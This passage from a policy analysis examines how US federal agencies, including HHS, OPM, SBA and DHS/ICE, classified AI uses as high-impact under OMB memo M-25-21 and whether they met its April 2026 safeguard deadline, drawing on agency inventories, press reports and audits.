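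FedScoop cautioned that it was "not clear" from the inventory whether HHS was misclassifying any uses, and HHS did not answer its repeated questions. Wirtschafter was surprised by the low number, because effects on "human health and safety" are "a category in high-impact built for them". That category comes from the definition of high-impact AI. OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact is narrower and covers matters such as diagnosis, treatment and the medical functions of devices. Much of what HHS does, including funding research and processing grants, falls outside that list. But Brookings counted 89 HHS uses that support health and medical services, so the nature of the department's work is unlikely to explain a total of only two high-impact uses.

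Outsiders have little other information to rely on. FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* noted that HHS left out the identifying codes that would let readers follow a use from year to year. Only one entry in its inventory gave the location of a privacy assessment.

### The personnel agency's reading

The most detailed defence of a narrow reading came from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the government. Its director, Kupor (2026), told agencies on 27 August in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that most common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact. OPM's chief information officer, Starr, wrote in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that agencies had been "overly cautious". He argued that an employee who tries AI risks accusations of misusing it, while the benefits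 go to others. Meanwhile, the government takes 87 days on average to hire someone, against a target of 80.

Hiring is on OMB's list, so Kupor had to explain why so many uses would escape the presumption. He argued that when an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, that work supplies the justification for the decision, and the AI's output does not. He accepted that human oversight alone is not enough and said that agencies should look at what really justifies a decision in practice. Alder reported this argument, but not the detailed conditions under which OPM would still treat a use as high-impact:

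| Use of AI | Usually not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting job criteria and interview questions | Officials revise the draft and validate it against the job's duties | Nobody documents that validation before use |
| Checking résumés against minimum qualifications | The official reviews the underlying documents and would reach the same result from them | Officials in practice approve the AI's output without that review |
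| Recommending matches or rejections | The official records an independent conclusion that cites the application | The official's reasons merely restate the AI's |
| Scoring and ranking candidates | Each score traces back to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers | The certifying official cannot review how the AI reached the score |

These conditions are stricter than the main conclusion suggests, and Kupor kept other duties for exempt uses, including checks on veterans' preference, accessibility, privacy and record-keeping. OPM consulted OMB, but Kupor's memo does not bind agencies. They still make their own determinations, and M-25-21 prevails if it conflicts with the memo.

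Agencies want AI in hiring mainly because it saves reading, but it saves little time if an official still reviews every application closely enough to reach the same result without it. An official who relies on the summaries instead no longer meets the condition. Kupor did let agencies establish accuracy through sampling, and let officials review how the AI derived a score "in summary form". The more an agency relies on these allowances, the weaker its claim that the official's judgement was independent.

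An agency also bases its determination on a planned workflow, but after months of use, officials may start approving outputs without checking them. Kupor's model wording sensibly has agencies revisit the decision if audits show that reviews are not working as documented. But the exemption removes M-25-21's requirement to monitor the tool, so an agency would have to choose to check whether the reviews are working.

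Anex-Ries told Alder that the memo was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions for working through the process. He objected mainly to how it treated tools that evaluate individual applicants. He said their summaries and recommendations would "pretty logically" have a large bearing on who gets the job, yet agencies would not have to apply the minimum practices to the tools. ICE had been more cautious in January, when DHS listed as high-impact a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to score ICE job applicants.

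### A fraud pilot at the Small Business Administration

Managers at the Small Business Administration (SBA) said its pilot to detect fraud in pandemic assistance loans was not high-impact. In September 2026, Bracken reported, the agency's inspector general disagreed and noted that the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

The inspector general had the better argument. OMB's list includes detecting fraudulent use of government services, so the managers needed a documented reason for their view. Bracken linked the pilot to a $300,000 contract that SBA had signed with Palantir in January. In a July news release on its wider work with the company, SBA (2026) said the tools would flag anomalies and possible signs of coordinated schemes. A flag could prompt an investigation, though the managers' best argument is that it might be only one piece of the evidence.

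The managers might have done better to rely on the exemption for pilots. If the pilot met the conditions, SBA would not have needed to argue about the high-impact label. But SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses, had not convened its AI governance board and had left the pilot out of its inventory. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had already found that SBA published its first inventory only in March 2026 and that officials could not explain why there had been none before (GAO, 2026). Given that record, the managers' answer looks more like a judgement made without any procedure than a careful reading of the definition.

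SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better way of identifying high-impact uses. This does not necessarily mean that SBA now considers the pilot high-impact.

### The argument over "principal basis"

Staff use AI to search files, transcribe interviews and correct drafts in nearly every kind of government decision. Supporters of a narrow test reasonably worry that if each of these uses needed an impact assessment and an independent review, agencies would spend their limited expertise on tools that rarely hurt anyone, and some would give up on useful ones. Vought's footnote to the definition took this concern into account.

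Wirtschafter told FedScoop that the test was "extremely narrow as a definition". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She said high-impact systems usually inform a person who then decides, and it "can be really hard to tell" whether such a system is a principal basis for the decision. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

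Both criticisms also apply to the Biden rules, because Young's definitions used the same test. However, she presumed that a listed use qualified if the AI merely controlled or significantly influenced the outcome. Friedler's alternative is clearer, but it would include the transcription and search tools that supporters of a narrow test want to leave out. Young's wording for the presumption falls between the two tests. OMB still uses it in its 2025 inventory guidance, which requires agencies to list research projects whose AI is in use to "control or significantly influence" decisions about individuals.

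Much of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the word "basis". Kupor takes it to mean the justification for a decision, which an official can supply from the evidence even if AI prepared the file. Anex-Ries is more concerned with what causes the outcome. An AI ranking can determine which applications an official reads carefully without appearing in the official's reasons, and an address from ELITE can determine where ICE officers go even though the legal grounds for an arrest are separate. The safeguards exist to catch errors that hurt people, and those errors do the same damage whether or not the official cites the AI. This favours the critics' reading for tools that rank people or direct officers to them, while the narrow reading works well enough for transcription and search.

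Agencies' explanations are so short that it is hard to tell which kind of tool they describe. Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the ACLU, told FedScoop that agencies were not publishing full analyses, so outsiders "can't double check" them. Anex-Ries could not say whether the HHS justifications, which were only two sentences long, reflected a "faithful" or an "opportunistic" reading of the definition.

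## The April 2026 deadline for safeguards

By 3 April 2026, agencies had to document that every high-impact use of AI met the minimum risk management practices. If a use did not, Vought's memo required the agency to "safely discontinue" it, unless it was a qualifying pilot or had a waiver.

The memo required agencies to be ready to report their compliance to OMB in periodic reviews, in the annual inventory or on request, but not to demonstrate it publicly on the deadline. Vought only encouraged them to update their public inventories more than once a year. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether an agency that published nothing in April had complied.

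### What agencies said and what they published

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. It also compared the inventories that agencies posted around the deadline with the versions from earlier in the year. The resulting story names 15 agencies, and for six of them the comparison is fairly detailed:

| Agency | What it told FedScoop | What its updated inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
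| Labor | All safeguards in place; anything that fell short paused or discontinued | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | Proper safeguards for its one high-impact use | Monitoring still in development; independent review not completed |
| Veterans Affairs | It had complied | Safeguard fields filled in for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others moved back to pre-deployment or retired |
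| State | No uses decommissioned | One high-impact pilot retired; two other uses met some requirements, with nothing on appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Still confirming the status of its uses | One use relabelled as not high-impact; safeguards incomplete for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | No reply | Two deployed high-impact uses relabelled as not high-impact |

Veterans Affairs provides the best evidence of agencies completing the safeguards, because it reported on far more uses than any other agency, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. Labor also reported full compliance, but its earlier inventory had not given risk levels, so readers cannot tell which uses it stopped, if any. The General Services Administration said it had not needed to terminate anything, but its inventory still gave no risk levels, so readers cannot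 check this.

NASA, State and the EPA had not finished implementing the required safeguards. An assurance from NASA's spokesperson conflicts with the agency's own inventory. FedScoop's podcast summary, *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*, lists all three among the agencies that had fulfilled the requirements, but the full article contradicts this.

The Energy Department and the EPA decided that three AI uses they had labelled high-impact were not, which removed the duty to apply the safeguards. Energy relabelled two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the EPA relabelled a records management system. Both decisions are defensible, since a records system or a general office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. The original labels may have been too cautious. But an agency short of time would have made the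 same change, and Energy gave FedScoop no explanation.

The memo requires agencies to withdraw uses that lack safeguards, so the four that Veterans Affairs pulled back may be a sign that the deadline worked. That depends on whether staff stopped using them, which can't be determined from a spreadsheet entry changed from "deployed" to "pre-deployment."

Three agencies, including SBA, had identified no high-impact uses. SBA's answer is weak evidence that it had none, because the agency had no process for identifying them. Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had neither replied to FedScoop nor posted an update. Transportation's silence is surprising, because its compliance plan the previous autumn had described a mandatory database of determinations and waivers.

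### Waivers in practice

FedScoop described only one waiver in use. It covered a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an Energy Department lab, that searches documents for lessons learned from past work. The department reported that its chief AI officer had waived the tool's independent review and told OMB about the waiver.

Energy did not need a waiver, because it listed the tool as not high-impact. The waiver also does not seem to meet Vought's conditions, since asking someone outside the project to review a document search tool would not normally increase risk or obstruct critical operations.

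According to a footnote in Vought's memo, the legal definition of "agency" excludes government-owned facilities run by contractors, including laboratories engaged in national defence research. Los Alamos plausibly fits that description, although the memo also covers AI that others use on an agency's behalf. The laboratory may have filled in the safeguard fields voluntarily, or someone may have changed the label after the waiver. Either way, the entry is weak evidence of how agencies would use waivers for risky systems.

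Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that waivers were worth watching as a sign of how implementation was going. Waivers have been rare so far, but that is weak evidence of compliance, because an agency that relabels a use or calls it a pilot doesn't need one. Most agencies did not mention waivers in their inventories, even though agencies without any must say so publicly under the memo.

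DHS has since given its chief AI officer a broader power. Wilkinson reported in October 2026 that a revised departmental directive lets the officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance or tracking of individuals. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy and Technology, objected that the officer could lift the surveillance ban without independent review, public notice or an expiry date.

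A waiver under the directive must be consistent with government-wide policy, so M-25-21's conditions should still apply if DHS waives one of the minimum practices. The department's own bans are more exposed to waivers because they go beyond what OMB requires. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, expected that any competent chief AI officer could explain away a conflict with other policies. The issue may soon arise at ICE, which in September awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that would enable the agency to monitor a million people. ICE said it would check any AI used under the contract against the directive, and Wilkinson reported no waiver for the contract.

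### Mobile Fortify

When an ICE officer uses Mobile Fortify to capture a face, fingerprints or an identity document, the app sends the images to CBP. CBP's systems compare them with government records and return possible matches with biographical details.

In DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* from January 2026, ICE listed the app as high-impact and in operation since 20 May 2025. It marked all eight safeguard fields "in progress", from testing before deployment to feedback from users. FedScoop highlighted four of these gaps at the time, and MeriTalk, another trade publication, also reported the unfinished independent review and training. The unfinished testing is at least as serious, since ICE had already been using the app for eight months. ICE also had not yet identified the app's potential impacts and wrote that it would do so during the assessment.

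ICE also wrote that it did not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, and referred readers to CBP's entry. That is a reasonable division of the technical work, but M-25-21 calls for testing that reflects real-world outcomes, and CBP's face-matching accuracy tests cannot measure how ICE officers act on a doubtful match.

OMB's one-year grace period arguably excused these gaps until 3 April. After that, ICE had to complete the safeguards, obtain a waiver or stop using the app.

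DHS posted its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had generally filled in the safeguard sections for high-impact uses, but did not mention Mobile Fortify. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) quoted the app's revised entry, from a version dated 12 June. ICE still listed the app as deployed and high-impact, and now answered the monitoring question with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." It gave no monitoring results or error rate. The June and July dates are compatible if DHS took a few weeks to publish the file.

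This is progress on paper, but it doesn't show when ICE put the monitoring in place. If that was after 3 April, ICE should have stopped using the app until the monitoring was in place, and neither outlet reported that it had. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that people should have "pretty big questions" about what happened between April and July to the uses that had lacked safeguards.

*Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) described a DHS document with plans to give local police facial recognition technology that federal immigration agents use. It isn't clear whether this is Mobile Fortify itself. If it relies on the same matching systems, though, DHS would have to consider the new users, because M-25-21 requires agencies to monitor for changes in how they use a system.

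### What else DHS changed in July

The July update changed the labels of several uses. CBP downgraded "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity" from high-impact to presumed high-impact but determined not to be, gave no reason, and erased its earlier safeguard entries. Bowman called this possibly the most troubling change, because CBP "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it." The blank fields may follow OMB's reporting guidance, but the missing explanation is harder to excuse because M-25-21 generally requires a public justification.

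DHS did explain its downgrade of the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use when screening visa applications. The department described it as an advanced search function whose outputs are not a principal basis for any decision. FedScoop reported that the tool also uses facial recognition to detect fraud, which makes the description look incomplete, but readers can at least dispute the reason because DHS published it.

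The only use that moved up was "Answer Engine", a screening tool that went live on 11 June. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) relabelled it as high-impact and reported on its safeguards, but considered an appeal process "not applicable". M-25-21 requires appeals only "when appropriate", but Bowman pointed out that the tool could contribute to someone being detained or prevented from travelling, and that person would have an obvious interest in appealing.

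ICE moved its licence plate tool, "License Plate Capture and Analysis", back to pilot status and deleted its safeguard entries, which had all been marked "in progress". The tool had been operational since September 2025. Vought's exemption for pilots covers a "proposed" use, a term that doesn't fit well with a tool that had been running for months before the deadline. ICE gave no reason for the change. The new status may be right if ICE reduced the tool to a small trial, but if officers continued using it as before, ICE avoided the deadline just by changing the tool's label.

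ICE also corrected its entry for a translation tool used in immigration interviews. In January, ICE had listed the tool as not yet deployed, but the new entry dates its deployment to June 2025. The high-impact tool had therefore been in use for about a year before the public inventory disclosed its use. Bowman praised the rest of the entry for naming the vendor, the risks and the measures against them.

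The uses ICE retired included "Hurricane Score", software that had since 2019 rated people living in the community while their immigration cases proceeded. It scored their risk of absconding from one to five, with five the highest. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that it had not helped ICE as intended. FedScoop reported no official reason, so it is unclear whether the deadline influenced the decision. ICE also retired the tool that scored job applicants' résumés, only months after introducing it.

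### Shutdowns and two years' notice

DHS had some excuse for being late. The 43-day shutdown had disrupted agencies in autumn 2025, and by the time FedScoop published its story on the deadline, a partial shutdown had limited DHS's operations for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings rejected that excuse: "I don't think the shutdown is an excuse for not meeting legal obligations." Veterans Affairs updated its inventory despite the autumn shutdown, and the partial shutdown does not explain why Justice or Commerce had posted nothing.

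A government shutdown can explain a late impact assessment, but not why officers continue to use the tool without one. The memo's alternative was to switch the AI off, which takes far less staff time than testing it.

Anex-Ries argued that agencies had been working on these practices since March 2024, when Young issued her memo. That December, DHS (2024) boasted of implementing "new and complex policies at a rapid pace" to meet the Biden-era timetable. The argument is weaker for Mobile Fortify and the licence plate tool, because ICE introduced them in 2025 and had less than a year to assess each before the deadline. But ICE knew the requirements before it introduced either tool.

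The critics also gave DHS some credit. Bowman said it deserved praise for revising its inventory instead of letting it "gather dust for a year", and Anex-Ries thought other agencies could learn from the attempt. People outside the department could see the erased entries and the corrected date for the translation tool only because DHS published the update, which opened it to criticism that an agency publishing once a year avoids by revealing less.

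### Audits and enforcement

When an agency completes an inventory field, it makes a specific public claim that reporters can compare with later versions of the inventory and with its spokespeople's statements. The entry does not prove that the testing was any good, that the reviewer was independent in practice or that the safeguard existed on 3 April. An admission that work is unfinished, like NASA's, is more convincing than a "yes" because the agency has no obvious reason to invent it.

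The Government Accountability Office (GAO) checked the January DHS inventory in February and found that it contained the required information, according to EconoTimes. That inventory listed every safeguard for Mobile Fortify as still in progress. GAO had checked whether DHS answered the questions, not whether the answers were true or satisfactory. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), however, argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

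Earlier audits give reason to doubt the answers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined the two cybersecurity uses in the DHS inventory and found that one was not AI. DHS expanded its review process in October 2024, but it still published the wrong status for the translation tool in January 2026. EconoTimes also cited an inspector general's audit that found 66 uses on DHS's internal list that the department had omitted from its public list without formal justification.

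OMB can examine agencies' records in its accountability reviews, but Vought set no penalty for missing the deadline and left agencies to stop their own non-compliant uses of AI. OMB does not seem to have publicly ordered any agency to stop such a use since April. The memo lets OMB request agencies' documentation without publishing it, so it may have pressed them privately.

GAO also does not seem to have published a government-wide audit of compliance with the deadline by early December 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, issued in October, concerns the Defense Department's programme for responsible AI. The nearest thing to an audit after the deadline is the SBA inspector general's advisory, which covers one small agency. Bracken reported that SBA's deputy chief information officer, responding to the advisory, acknowledged that the agency had not completed every OMB requirement. The inspector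 general will close the recommendations only when SBA provides evidence that it has carried them out.
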